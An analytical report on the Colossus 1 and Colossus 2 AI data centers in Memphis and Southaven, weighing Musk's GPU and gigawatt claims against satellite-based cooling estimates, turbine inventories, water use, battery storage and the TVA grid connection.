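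A count by building also supports Musk's total. In August, iXBT reported more than 330,000 GPUs for a building called Macrohard and 220,000 for another called Macroharder, or about 550,000 together. Another paragraph in the article gives Macrohard 220,000, but only the higher number fits Musk's total. A third building, Minihard, was under construction and would hold 220,000 GB300s in a smaller space. The batch that Musk expected around October 1 would plausibly go there. The November and December batches may be for Gun Range and Spam, the two Southaven data centers that ServerNews reported in November, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

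SpaceX's nameplate figures, which include GPUs not yet running, provide a rough check. At SpaceX's ratings, three blocks at Colossus 2 would bring the two sites to 970 MW, close to the 1.0 GW SpaceX reported for March 31. Five blocks would bring them to 1,410 MW, close to the 1.4 GW it reported for June 30.

The 550,000 GPUs were probably already in the buildings by the end of June. One installed but idle block would explain most of the power missing from SpaceX's disclosed clusters in both March and June, but because the figures are rounded, the gap could have other explanations.

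The September figure fits less well. SpaceX reported a nameplate figure of 1.7 GW for September 30, but it should have been about 1.85 GW if the whole batch due around October 1 had been in place. The reported figure is enough for between 120,000 and 170,000 of the 220,000 GPUs. The batch was probably still arriving, so either Musk's schedule was a little optimistic or he was describing the start of a gradual process. The chief financial officer's forecast of nearly 2 GW by the end of October would fit the complete batch.

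His forecast for the end of the year is 2.5 to 3 GW. At SpaceX's ratings, the two sites would reach about 2.3 GW with the November batch and about 2.7 GW with the December batch as well. Reaching even 2.5 GW would therefore require roughly half of the December GPUs, which Musk said would arrive only with luck. SpaceX's nameplate figure for December 31 will help check both deliveries.

### The claim of a million GPUs

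When xAI announced its funding round in January 2026, it said it was "ending the year with over one million H100 GPU equivalents". That figure measures computing capacity; about 340,000 GPUs were actually running, 230,000 at Colossus 1 and 110,000 at Colossus 2. 央广网 and Wallstreetcn also mention a separate plan to have a million Nvidia GPUs of any type in Memphis by 2026.

Epoch AI gives the capacity of Colossus 2 both in H100-equivalents and in calculations per second with 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 1.98 quadrillion calculations per second for one H100. Epoch AI counts the first 110,000 GB200s as 278,000 H100-equivalents, so each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, or 5 quadrillion calculations per second. It uses the same rate for the GB300, whose main advantages over the GB200 are more memory and faster calculation with even shorter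 numbers.

To reach a million at that rate, xAI would have needed about 317,000 Blackwell GPUs on top of its 200,000 H100s and H200s. The table shows how the total depends on which GPUs xAI counted.

| GPUs included, at both sites | Blackwell GPUs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Running in January, by Epoch AI's estimate | 140,000 | 554,000 |
| With the second block at Colossus 2 | 250,000 | 832,000 |
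| With a third block as well | 360,000 | 1,110,000 |

The claim of a million H100-equivalents holds only if most of a third block is counted. Based on SpaceX's nameplate figure, three blocks were apparently in the buildings by March 31, so the claim was probably accurate for installed hardware by then. Its accuracy on December 31 is doubtful. Epoch AI still counted only one running block on January 13, although satellite images cannot show GPUs waiting indoors for power or cooling.

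A more generous conversion could also have raised the number. Blackwell GPUs can calculate with 4-bit numbers, for which the H100 has no special hardware, and a GB200's 4-bit speed is about five times an H100's 8-bit speed. At that rate, the GPUs running in January come to roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, still short of a million. Read strictly, the sentence covers everything xAI had at the end of the year, so it may also include GPUs xAI rented from cloud providers to answer users' questions. Most likely, xAI counted chips that it had received, or was about to receive, but had not yet switched on.

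Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites combined pass a million a few months later, rising from 832,000 H100-equivalents in early April to about 1.39 million in mid-June. Musk's September count brings the total to about 1.67 million at the same conversion rate. The sites then had 780,000 actual GPUs, and the batch due around October 1 would bring them to exactly one million.

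## Cooling the chips, and what the coolers show about power

Each GPU at Colossus 2 gives off about two kilowatts of heat, which xAI has to remove from the building. The cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. In January 2026, Epoch AI used this equipment to estimate how much of the announced gigawatt could be running.

### From the chip to the outside air

A computer turns practically all of its electricity into heat. The current heats the circuits, and the results of the calculation carry away almost no energy. A rack that draws 140 kilowatts therefore gives off about 140 kilowatts of heat, and a gigawatt of computers gives off about a gigawatt.

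Racks in ordinary data centers draw about 10 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and large fans and air conditioners can cope with that. The racks at Colossus 2 draw more than ten times as much and need liquid. The reason is in the formula for any coolant:

Heat removed per second = coolant flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

If the coolant warms by 10 °C on its way through a 140-kilowatt rack, the rack needs 3.3 liters of water per second. Cooling it with air would take almost 12 cubic meters per second, about 3,500 times the volume, through a cabinet with a footprint of about half a square meter.

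In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through metal plates on top of the processors and picks up their heat. The coolant then passes the heat to a separate water loop that runs through the building and out to the cooling equipment. At Colossus 1, a unit at the base of each rack pumps the coolant and keeps it apart from the building's water, as measuredai describes. Liquid-cooled coils in the rack's rear door catch the heat that the servers' fans blow out. Less is public about the inside of Colossus 2, but its racks are almost certainly also liquid-cooled, since air alone could not cool them.

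Colossus 2 began with air-cooled chillers, boxes about the size of a shipping container with rows of small fans on top. Like a refrigerator, a chiller uses a compressor to move heat from the water into a refrigerant, and the fans pull outside air over the hot refrigerant coils. This can cool the water below the outside air temperature, but it typically takes one unit of electricity for every three or four units of heat moved. That electricity is a large part of the difference between IT power and facility power.

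Since late 2025 xAI has added large arrays of fans beside the buildings. Most of these are probably dry coolers, which blow outside air over pipes that contain the warm water. They have no compressor, so they use much less electricity than coolers with compressors, but they cannot cool the water below the temperature of the air. The heat they remove is roughly proportional to the difference between the water and air temperatures. With water at 45 °C, a dry cooler removes about four times as much heat on a 5 °C winter day as on a 35 °C summer afternoon.

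An adiabatic cooler is a dry cooler that, on hot days, evaporates water into the incoming air to cool it before it reaches the pipes. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted around 130 dry coolers and 135 adiabatic units in the design for 400 MW of IT capacity at Colossus 2, or about 1.5 MW per unit. Epoch AI lists only air-cooled equipment at the site and does not mention adiabatic units. The two types can look much alike from above, but the mix affects how much water the site uses.

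### Why cooling sets an upper limit

If the computers produce heat faster than the outdoor equipment removes it, the water in the loop gets warmer. A larger volume of water warms more slowly, but with a cooling shortfall of 100 MW, even 10,000 cubic meters, enough to fill four Olympic swimming pools, would warm by 10 °C in 70 minutes. The GPUs would then slow down or switch off to avoid damage.

Cooling capacity therefore limits how much computing a site can sustain, regardless of how many GPUs or generators it has. It does not show how much computing is happening, because a company may install coolers months before the chips arrive and usually wants spares in case of breakdowns. The limit is also higher in cold weather, so a cautious analyst checks what the coolers could do in winter before concluding that they are too small.

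### Water and the unfinished recycling plant

Evaporation is the cheapest way to get rid of heat, but it uses water. Removing a megawatt of heat entirely by evaporation takes about 9,400 gallons a day. Colossus 1 now relies entirely on evaporation. According to Epoch AI, xAI had disconnected or removed all of that site's air-cooled chillers by February 2026, leaving only cooling towers. Colossus 2 probably uses much less water per megawatt, because its chillers use none and its adiabatic units run dry for most of the year.

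The water comes from the Memphis Sand Aquifer, which also supplies the region's drinking water. xAI buys it from the city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), and has no wells of its own. In 2024 MLGW estimated that Colossus 1 would need up to a million gallons a day for 150 MW, according to Fortune. In June 2026 the advocacy group Protect Our Aquifer said the Colossus facilities were using more than 800,000 gallons a day by MLGW's meters, according to measuredai. MLGW's nearby wellfield was already pumping well over 20 million gallons a day, so xAI's share is noticeable but small.

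The metered 800,000 gallons a day is surprisingly little. At the utility's 2024 ratio, it would be enough for only about 120 MW, while Colossus 1's full 340 MW would need about 2.3 million gallons a day. The readings may include months before Anthropic moved in, when many of the GPUs were idle, or cool weather, when the towers evaporated less. The 2024 figure was also a maximum, so it may overstate typical use. Without knowing the period the readings cover, it is hard to say which explanation is right.

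xAI promised Memphis a plant that would replace aquifer water with treated wastewater. The design takes up to 13.5 million gallons a day from a municipal treatment works and cleans it with bacteria and membranes until it is fit for industrial cooling. xAI says this would spare the aquifer about 13 million gallons a day. That is more than a dozen times what the Colossus facilities were using in June, and enough to carry off almost 1.4 GW of heat by evaporation. The saving could be that large only if xAI's own water use grew enormously or other customers took most of the supply. The state permit already names one other customer, a nearby gas power plant owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA).

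Construction of the water recycling plant began in October 2025 and had stopped by April 8, 2026, when the project's engineer told Hardiman that work was on hold (*XAI water recycling plant on indefinite pause*). 512 Pixels' *xAI's Memphis Water Treatment Plant 'on an Indefinite Pause'* quotes him as saying that the company was reviewing the most efficient way to build the plant. According to ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight*, however, xAI said that it was giving priority to more immediate projects, and Musk wrote that Colossus 2 had to be finished and "extremely stable" first. Cost may also have been a factor. xAI had described the plant as an $80 million project, but MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, told the city council in April that it would probably cost closer to $200 million.

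In June the mayor, Paul Young, said that the company had committed to resuming construction by the first quarter of 2027. According to Wastewater Digest (2026), McGowen said it could not restart at once because the original engineering team had left. *Public Urges Written Confirmation on Wastewater Treatment Facility* (Johnson, 2026) reported that residents wanted the promise in writing. The company sent a letter in September, and on November 20 city officials confirmed its date for resuming construction. The Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume* reported that work is due to restart in January 2027. Until the plant opens, the data centers will continue to use drinking water.

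### How Epoch AI gets from fans to megawatts

Because so much heat has to leave through equipment outdoors, an analyst can estimate a data center's power without going inside. Epoch AI does it in roughly this order:

1. It buys satellite images of the site, or orders new ones, and looks for cooling equipment around the buildings and on the roofs. Images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less are sharp enough to show individual fans.
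2. It identifies the type of equipment. Cooling towers have a few fans several feet across, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones in a grid.
3. It counts the units and the fans on each, and measures the fans' diameter and the floor space of the unit.
4. It puts these measurements into a statistical model, which it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products. The result is the amount of heat that one unit can remove.
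5. It multiplies by the number of units and divides by a "cooling overhead", because the equipment also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting.

The last step in symbols is:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Epoch AI then compares the result with other available evidence, such as generator permits, turbine capacity, drone footage and the company's own chip counts.

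The method worked best for a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers there, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter, and used its model to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which equals about 212 MW at the standard conversion of 4,396 watts for every three gallons per minute.

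At Colossus 2, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers in an image from September 8, 2025, and estimated that they could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers on August 22 and also estimated about 200 MW, which it considered enough for 110,000 GB200s. When SpaceX first published figures months later, it gave 110,000 GPUs and 210 MW of compute power for its first cluster, about 5 percent more power than both groups had estimated.

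### How wrong the estimates can be

The method is not always this accurate. The same chiller can remove more or less heat depending on how fast its fans run and how warm the water is, and satellite images don't show either. According to the product specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice Epoch AI's estimate.

In practice the errors have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost perfect. Where it had some other reference value, such as a chip count, Epoch AI earlier reported that its estimates were within a factor of 1.5. In the current version of the methodology, they range from 77 to 118 percent of the reference value. But Epoch AI adjusted the model using those same reference values, which partly explains the better fit. The older factor of 1.5 is probably a safer guide for a site that wasn't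 used to adjust the model.

Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower model to a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The fans were part of air-cooled condensers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* includes a case study of Colossus 1, giving Epoch AI's estimates for the site as roughly 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The study is not an independent test, since its author had helped annotate Epoch AI's images, but the wide range shows how imprecise such estimates can be. Cooling equipment alone can distinguish a 300 MW site from a 1 GW site, but not from a 400 MW site.

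### The estimate of January 19

Because of limited cooling, Epoch AI did not expect Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt until May. In its reply to Musk's post, it wrote that the site did not have enough cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter. Tom's Hardware put the existing cooling capacity at 350 MW in an article that 3DTested reprinted.

This surprised some readers because the Ukrainian site Komersant had reported on January 18 that Epoch AI's analysts had found xAI to be the first company to pass a gigawatt. Komersant may have mistaken Epoch AI's November forecast for a measurement.

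Coolers with 350 MW of capacity can cool at most about 160,000 of the planned 550,000 GPUs, even with no other heat to remove.

Epoch AI's conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. The specifications allow a true capacity of at most twice the estimate, or 700 MW. Cooling a gigawatt of IT power would take almost three times the estimate. Even if the gigawatt covers the whole facility and overhead is 40 percent, the computers would use about 714 MW, slightly more than the coolers could have handled. Epoch AI could have missed or misidentified some equipment, as it did in Wisconsin, but by then it had followed this site through several images, and its chiller count agreed with SemiAnalysis's.

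### From 239 to 946 megawatts

Epoch AI's page for Colossus 2 now gives a January figure even lower than 350 MW. All the dates except the projection's are those of the satellite images.

| Date | Cooling equipment | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | Air-cooled chillers | 239 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | More chillers; first fan array almost complete, two more apparently under construction | 239 MW |
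| April 6, 2026 | First array running, second about half built, another begun at Building 2 | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | Enough for about 850 MW of IT power | 946 MW |
| February 25, 2027 (projected) | Enough for about 1,390 MW, plus mobile coolers | 1,531 MW |

The January figure of 350 MW is the heat that the outdoor equipment could remove, while the January figure of 239 MW is the power of the GPUs that Epoch AI believes were running. The lower figure is based on SpaceX's later filing, so Epoch AI cannot have had it in January. Depending on the cooling overhead, 350 MW of cooling could support 250 to 350 MW of IT power. That was enough for the first cluster, with some to spare, but the second cluster needed another 251 MW, and less than half of it could have run at full power on the remaining capacity.

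The forecast for May was about right if it referred to facility power, the measure Epoch AI uses for its gigawatt milestone. If facility power grew steadily from 640 MW in early April to 1,230 MW in mid-June, it passed a gigawatt in the second half of May.

The June estimate of 946 MW is less certain than it appears. Epoch AI says its cooling and turbine calculations support the 830 MW of server power on which that estimate is based. But those calculations gave about 850 and 900 MW of IT power, so they should be compared with the 946 MW. The cooling was about 10 percent too small for 946 MW, and the turbines about 5 percent. Both differences are well within the margin of error. They could also mean that xAI could not run every GPU at full power on a hot day, or that SpaceX's 830 MW already included the other computing equipment, in which case the cooling was sufficient.

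The generators, at least, soon stopped being a constraint. By July the power plant had a capacity of about 1,775 MW, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. With a quarter of that in reserve, more than 1,300 MW would be left.

Epoch AI last updated its page for the site on August 12, using images up to June 23. In mid-September, *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) still used the same numbers, with a total of 1.29 GW for the two Memphis sites. Epoch AI's projection for early 2027 covers three buildings and predates Musk's announcement of two more in Southaven. Even for those three, the cooling Epoch AI expects is about 140 MW short of the projected IT power, and Epoch AI assumes that xAI will make up the difference with mobile coolers.

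Some newer evidence of the site's size comes from a news report rather than satellites. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported on December 1 that the new grid connection added nearly a gigawatt of demand. The site could be well above its June size if the turbines are still running too, or about the same size if grid power has replaced them.

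### Could "gigawatt" have meant something else?

Neither Musk nor xAI seems to have publicly answered Epoch AI's estimate. The only reply in the Tom's Hardware article came from the chatbot Grok, which said the launch might be happening in phases. Grok does not speak for the company, and there is no reason to think it had access to xAI's construction schedule. Still, the suggestion is reasonable, and there are several ways to defend the January post along these lines.

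Planned capacity doesn't explain Musk's claim well, although the plan for 550,000 GPUs did amount to a gigawatt by every usual measure. He wrote that the cluster was "now operational" and that upgrades to 1.5 GW would follow in April, which only makes sense if the first gigawatt was already there. Plans would also be a poor basis for calling it the first in the world, since Epoch AI already expected a Microsoft site to need 3.3 GW.

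He could have meant GPUs that were installed but not yet running, which satellite images cannot rule out. SpaceX's own nameplate figure leaves at most about 680 MW for Colossus 2's GPUs at the end of March. With generous allowances for other equipment and cooling, a facility able to run them all would need almost exactly a gigawatt. So the claim could be true of installed hardware if nearly everything there in March had already arrived by January 17. Nothing public shows that it had, and xAI could not have cooled it all, so some of those GPUs would not have been operational in any ordinary sense.

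Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together had about 580 MW of IT power in January, or 750 MW with cooling and losses, which is still less than a gigawatt.

The last possibility is that Musk was counting generating capacity. This measure gives the highest number for a given set of chips, because the generators have to cover the hottest day of the year and leave a margin for maintenance. In an interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, he estimated that 110,000 GB300s need about 300 MW of generation, and that cooling in Memphis can add 40 percent. SpaceX's figure of 220 MW for such a block, plus 40 percent, comes to 308 MW, so his 300 MW seems to leave little or nothing for the 20 to 25 percent reserve he also mentioned. With the reserve, a block would need 370 to 385 MW.

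That is still far below a gigawatt for the one block that was running. The generators probably couldn't supply a gigawatt either. Pallone (2026), a Democratic congressman who wrote to Musk about the turbines, counted at least 27 on the site by January 6. Even if all 27 had been 35 MW units, among the larger models there, they would have produced 945 MW with none in reserve.

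## Where the electricity comes from

In January 2026, the 27 gas turbines for Colossus 2 had a combined rating of 576 MW, according to an inventory in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026). In that settlement, xAI accepted dates for removing its temporary turbines from Southaven. xAI gave the state the model, rating and arrival date of every unit, so the public record is more exact about the site's power supply than about its computers.

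The 27 turbines could produce 505 MW at the output xAI expected from them, well above the roughly 310 MW that the first cluster needed with cooling. Thermal drone images in *'A different set of rules'*, Floodlight's investigation of the plant, show 15 of the 27 running in late January. The 15 largest have a combined rating of just under 380 MW, and the 15 smallest would produce about 200 MW, so 15 running turbines are consistent with a load of 310 MW. The images show only one moment, but they are independent of the evidence from the chip counts and the coolers, and they also suggest that only one cluster was running.

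### Why xAI did not wait for the grid

Before a utility connects a very large customer, it has to study the effect on its network, build lines and substations, and make sure it can generate enough power for the hour of highest demand in the year. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports waits of more than five years in Virginia and in PJM, the grid that covers much of the eastern United States.

xAI had already been through a fast version of this process at Colossus 1. The board of TVA, the federal corporation that generates the region's electricity, approved 150 MW for that site in November 2024. The power arrived on May 1, 2025, eight months after the machine had started on mobile generators. Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025), in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, called this remarkably fast.

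xAI and the city utility, MLGW, discussed supplying between 260 MW and 1.1 GW to Colossus 2, but measuredai found that xAI never filed a final request. MLGW supplied the site with about half a megawatt for general use. According to Scientific American, the grid could not deliver enough electricity on xAI's schedule.

The first cluster was running by October 2025, and grid power reached the site in late November 2026, so generating its own electricity gained xAI about 13 months. The true gain may be smaller, since xAI could have applied to TVA for grid power as soon as it bought the warehouse. But even a connection as quick as Colossus 1's would have been tight for an October 2025 start.

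xAI put the generators in Mississippi because of local politics as well as land. People in Memphis had objected to the turbines at Colossus 1, and in May 2025 the Greater Memphis Chamber said the new site would not use any turbines in the city. Mississippi's regulators let xAI run trailer-mounted turbines for up to a year without an air permit, and that decision led to a lawsuit.

### The turbine fleet

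A gas turbine compresses air, burns natural gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a shaft that drives a generator. Large power stations usually capture the leftover heat to make steam and drive a second turbine. The turbines at Southaven don't capture this heat, so they burn more gas for the same electricity, but a crew can deliver one on trailers and start it within weeks.

The state's inventory contains 34 TM2500s from GE Vernova, 21 FT8s from Mitsubishi and 14 smaller Titan 130s from Solar Turbines, which is part of Caterpillar. Adding them up by arrival date gives:

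| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Rated capacity | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2025 | 18 | 405 MW | 364 MW |
| January 6, 2026 | 27 | 576 MW | 505 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 37 | 876 MW | 805 MW |
| May 15, 2026 | 58 | 1,461 MW | 1,387 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | 60 | 1,506 MW | 1,432 MW |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 1,776 MW | 1,702 MW |

No turbines arrived between January 6 and March 24. Then 31 arrived in less than seven weeks, adding 885 MW. Epoch AI first saw the second cluster in place on April 6. The two clusters together have about 490 MW of IT power, so the turbines on site before March 24 could at best barely have run both, in cool weather and with nothing in reserve.

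Earlier estimates of the fleet were less accurate. In September 2025 Ontiveros and colleagues reported seven 35 MW turbines operating at Southaven and counted about 460 MW installed or under construction. That total covered both states, according to Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility*. Seven 35 MW units plus the 12 smaller ones then in Memphis would total about 440 MW. But the inventory lists seven Titan 130s of 16.5 MW each, which arrived between August 1 and 21, and 11 TM2500s that followed within days. It includes no 35 MW units. The analysts probably overestimated the capacity of the seven Titan 130s by mistaking them for a larger model from the same manufacturer, but still underestimated the plant's total capacity because they missed most of the TM2500s.

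Later satellite counts were more accurate. Cleanview counted 59 turbines in an image from May 13, 2026, one more than the inventory lists for that date. It estimated their capacity at 1.3 GW, which was about 10 percent too low.

Turbines of this kind burn roughly 230 million cubic feet of gas a day for each gigawatt they produce. The site was a gas-fired power station before xAI bought it, so it probably has a bigger gas supply than Cleanview found. Cleanview describes only a small domestic line, which could not carry nearly enough gas to produce a gigawatt.

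### Rented turbines and a joint venture

New turbines can take years to arrive because manufacturers have long order books, so xAI rented turbines instead. Its main supplier is Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a New York-listed company that owns generators and rents them out. In September 2025 Solaris had about 600 MW of turbines in service, of which about 400 MW served xAI. Solaris owned or had ordered 1,700 MW in total and had promised 1,140 MW of that to xAI, with about 240 MW for Colossus 1 and 900 MW for a joint venture. Solaris also rented turbines from other companies when its own were not ready.

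The joint venture, Stateline Power, dates from April 2025. Solaris owns 50.1 percent and xAI owns 49.9 percent. Solaris operates the turbines, and the venture rents them to xAI under a seven-year contract. Its stake gives xAI a claim on equipment that other data center companies also want, while Solaris keeps control.

Most of that equipment is for a permanent plant, which xAI is building on the same land. The plant's air permit, from March 2026, covers 41 turbines:

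- 17 Titan 130s of 16.5 MW each, or about 280 MW;
- 16 Titan 350s of 35 MW each, or 560 MW;
- eight ProEnergy units of 50 MW each, or 400 MW.

The 41 turbines add up to 1,240 MW. measuredai reports that xAI rents all of them through Stateline, but the venture's capacity is only about 900 MW. The 33 Titans total 840 MW, and Solaris paid its share of the venture with purchase orders for Solar Turbines equipment. More likely, Stateline owns the Titans and the ProEnergy units come from somewhere else.

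SpaceX has also started buying turbines. On April 30, 2026, it agreed to acquire a fleet of mobile units in a deal due to close in May. Some of the turbines that arrived that spring may have come from this purchase, but the inventory does not list their owners.

### Rated and usable capacity

Operators can never count on a power plant's full rating, which matters more when there is no grid to fall back on. Part of the shortfall already appears in the inventory, where xAI expected 13 MW from each Titan 130, a turbine rated at 16.5 MW. Hot weather can't explain this gap, because the 13 MW figure is for air at 59 °F and 60 percent humidity, the standard conditions for rating a turbine.

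Turbines produce less power in Memphis's hot summers because hot air is thinner and less of it passes through them. Output typically falls by 10 to 20 percent at 95 °F. Turbines also need regular maintenance and sometimes break down.

In mid-June the plant had 60 turbines, rated at 1,506 MW and expected to produce 1,432 MW. If a hot afternoon reduced that output by 15 percent, 1,217 MW would remain. With three average units also out of service, the plant could supply about 1,160 MW, or 77 percent of its rating. Epoch AI estimates that the whole site needed about 1,230 MW that month. On these assumptions, the plant would have fallen slightly short on the hottest afternoons if every GPU had been running at full power. Nine more turbines arrived between July 9 and 15.

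An advantage of using many small turbines is that when one 30 MW unit fails, the site loses only about 2 percent of its supply. xAI has also ordered five turbines of about 380 MW each from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan, for a total of 1,900 MW. A site that relied on them would need a far larger reserve to cover the loss of one.

### Over the state line

The building that xAI refitted in Southaven is 0.9 miles from the power plant, and the original Colossus 2 warehouse is a few hundred feet farther, across the road that runs along the state line. xAI's tax agreement with Southaven describes temporary overhead lines and permanent underground ones to carry electricity from the plant to the computers.

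These lines run at medium voltage, the level utilities use to distribute power around a town. Delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current, which requires thicker cables or more of them. At 34,500 volts, a common medium voltage, a gigawatt needs about 16,700 amperes, enough to require dozens of heavy cables side by side. That is practical for a mile but would be wasteful over a long distance, because the heat lost in a cable rises with the square of the current.

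At the data center, the lines reach switchgear, which can isolate a faulty circuit, and then transformers, which lower the voltage. The Megapacks connect at medium voltage, before the transformers. Inside the racks, power supplies convert the alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts, and small converters beside the chips lower the voltage to around one volt.

### Why training makes the power jump

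The GPUs in a training run work in step, so their combined power use peaks while they compute and drops while they wait for data from one another. Power use is steadier in an ordinary data center because its thousands of customers start and stop at different times. Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey cite Google measurements in which the power use of an ordinary cloud data center fluctuated by about 1.5 MW and that of an AI data center by about 15 MW.

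Some changes in power draw last milliseconds, such as when the software pauses to save a copy of the model. Others last a few seconds, when a slow link holds up the exchange of corrections. When a large run ends with no other job ready, most of the load disappears at once. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3 on a cluster of 24,000 H100s that drew only about 30 MW.

Turbines cannot follow changes this fast. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, fossil-fuel generators change their output by 5 to 50 MW per minute. Suppose that 15 turbines with a combined rating of 350 MW are supplying the first cluster, and that its 210 MW computing load falls by half for one second while the GPUs exchange corrections. Even at 50 MW per minute each, the turbines would need more than eight seconds to reduce their output by 105 MW, and by then the GPUs would be back at full power.

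In the meantime, the surplus energy goes into the spinning shafts. If the machines store a plausible three seconds' worth of full output in their rotation, they hold 1,050 megajoules. One second of the 105 MW surplus adds 105 megajoules, or 10 percent. This makes the shafts spin about 5 percent faster and raises the frequency of the current from 60 hertz to about 63. The operator of the Texas grid treats anything above 60.4 hertz as dangerous, because generators and other equipment start to disconnect to protect themselves. The frequency would hardly change on a public grid, where thousands of generators would share the surplus, but a data center with its own small power plant lacks that protection.

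A battery can respond within milliseconds. It charges when the computers' power draw drops and discharges when it rises, which keeps the load on the turbines nearly steady. This smoothing requires a lot of battery power but very little stored energy. To absorb the whole 105 MW, xAI would need about 53 Megapacks at 2 MW each, but they would take in only 29 kilowatt-hours during that second, about as much as an American home uses in a day.

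Musk has described swings of 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which are smaller but faster than in this example. According to measuredai, Megapacks remove more than 70 percent of the variation. It also mentions Tesla field data in which the generators' power and frequency became unsteady and the generators began to vibrate when the batteries were off. These numbers come from the company that sells the batteries and its chief executive, but the general effect is hard to doubt given the physics.

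Operators can also smooth the load with software that gives waiting GPUs meaningless calculations, so that their consumption stays level. Engineers wrote a setting that does this for PyTorch, a standard tool for training models, with a name ending in "no_powerplant_blowup". At a gigawatt, the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Capacitors can absorb the shortest spikes but run out too quickly to cover a pause of several seconds.

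The Megapacks also protect the site when a turbine fails. If a 30 MW unit stops and a replacement takes ten minutes to start, 15 Megapacks can supply the missing 5 megawatt-hours. Without them, xAI would have to keep extra turbines running at part load all the time.

### How long the batteries could carry the site

A Megapack 2 XL, the model measuredai describes at the Colossus sites, stores a little over 3.9 megawatt-hours (MWh) and can deliver about 2 MW. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 Megapacks at Colossus 2 in a satellite image from July 2026. Company and utility executives called the installation the nation's biggest battery. Neither Tesla nor xAI has confirmed the number, according to Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026).

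SemiAnalysis counted 1,377 Megapacks in November. At 3.9 megawatt-hours (MWh) each, they would hold 5.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh), but xAI's planned storage is 3.3 GWh, which would take only about 850 units. Even if the count includes Colossus 1, that site has at most about 240 units, too few to explain the difference. The plan may be older than the latest deliveries, or some of the units may be smaller or not yet connected.

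Fully charged, the 720 Megapacks hold 720 × 3.9 MWh, or about 2,800 MWh. With every turbine off, they could supply the site's estimated June facility power of 1,230 MW for 2,800 / 1,230 = 2.3 hours. The last column of the table uses 950 MW for the new grid connection, which Musk describes as almost a gigawatt.

| Batteries | Energy | Carrying the whole site as of June | Replacing 950 MW from the grid |
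|---|---|---|---|
| 720 Megapacks (July count) | 2.8 GWh | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Planned storage | 3.3 GWh | 2.7 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 1,377 Megapacks (November count) | 5.4 GWh | 4.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

These are upper limits, because a battery that has to absorb surges as well as supply them can't stay completely full, and xAI would want to keep some charge for the next fault.

The amount of power the batteries can deliver at once is also uncertain. Cleanview gives 324 MW for 168 Megapacks at Colossus 1, almost 2 MW each, but elsewhere on the same page it gives 120 MW for 119 of them, about 1 MW each. These rates fit batteries that empty in two hours and four hours, respectively. The 720 units at Colossus 2 could therefore supply about 1.4 GW or about 0.7 GW. SpaceX told investors that it had deployed the first gigawatt-scale Megapack installation in 2026, according to Eka VC's *50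 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*. The glossary of SpaceX's *S-1/A* defines "gigawatt-scale" as infrastructure designed to generate, transmit or consume approximately a gigawatt or more. The July count would meet this definition at the higher rate but not at the lower one.

### The TVA connection

On November 29, 2026, Musk posted a short video on X and wrote that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA's grid "at half a megavolt". He said the link would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) noted the same day that he had not said when the power would start flowing and that TVA had published nothing about the connection. TVA has since confirmed the connection, but not its size.

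Half a megavolt is 500,000 volts, the voltage of TVA's main long-distance lines. At that voltage, a gigawatt needs only about 1,150 amperes, which one line can carry. The voltage makes Musk's figure believable, because the expense would be hard to justify for 100 or 200 MW. An earlier sign of the plan came in June, when measuredai described a substation beside the Memphis warehouse with equipment for 230,000 to 500,000 volts. measuredai thought the substation was for distributing xAI's own power, but that power travels only about a mile and doesn't need such a high voltage.

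TVA's board had approved the supply on August 20. In its summary of the meeting, TVA (2026) listed the approval only as "Load Greater than 100 megawatts", without a customer or an amount. The Memphis *Commercial Appeal* identified the customer as MZX Tech, the xAI subsidiary that owns the Southaven power plant. Voltgrid News treated 100 MW as the documented size and observed that Musk's figure was up to ten times as large. But the board has to approve any firm supply above 100 MW, so the phrase describes the kind of approval and would be the same for 101 MW or a gigawatt.

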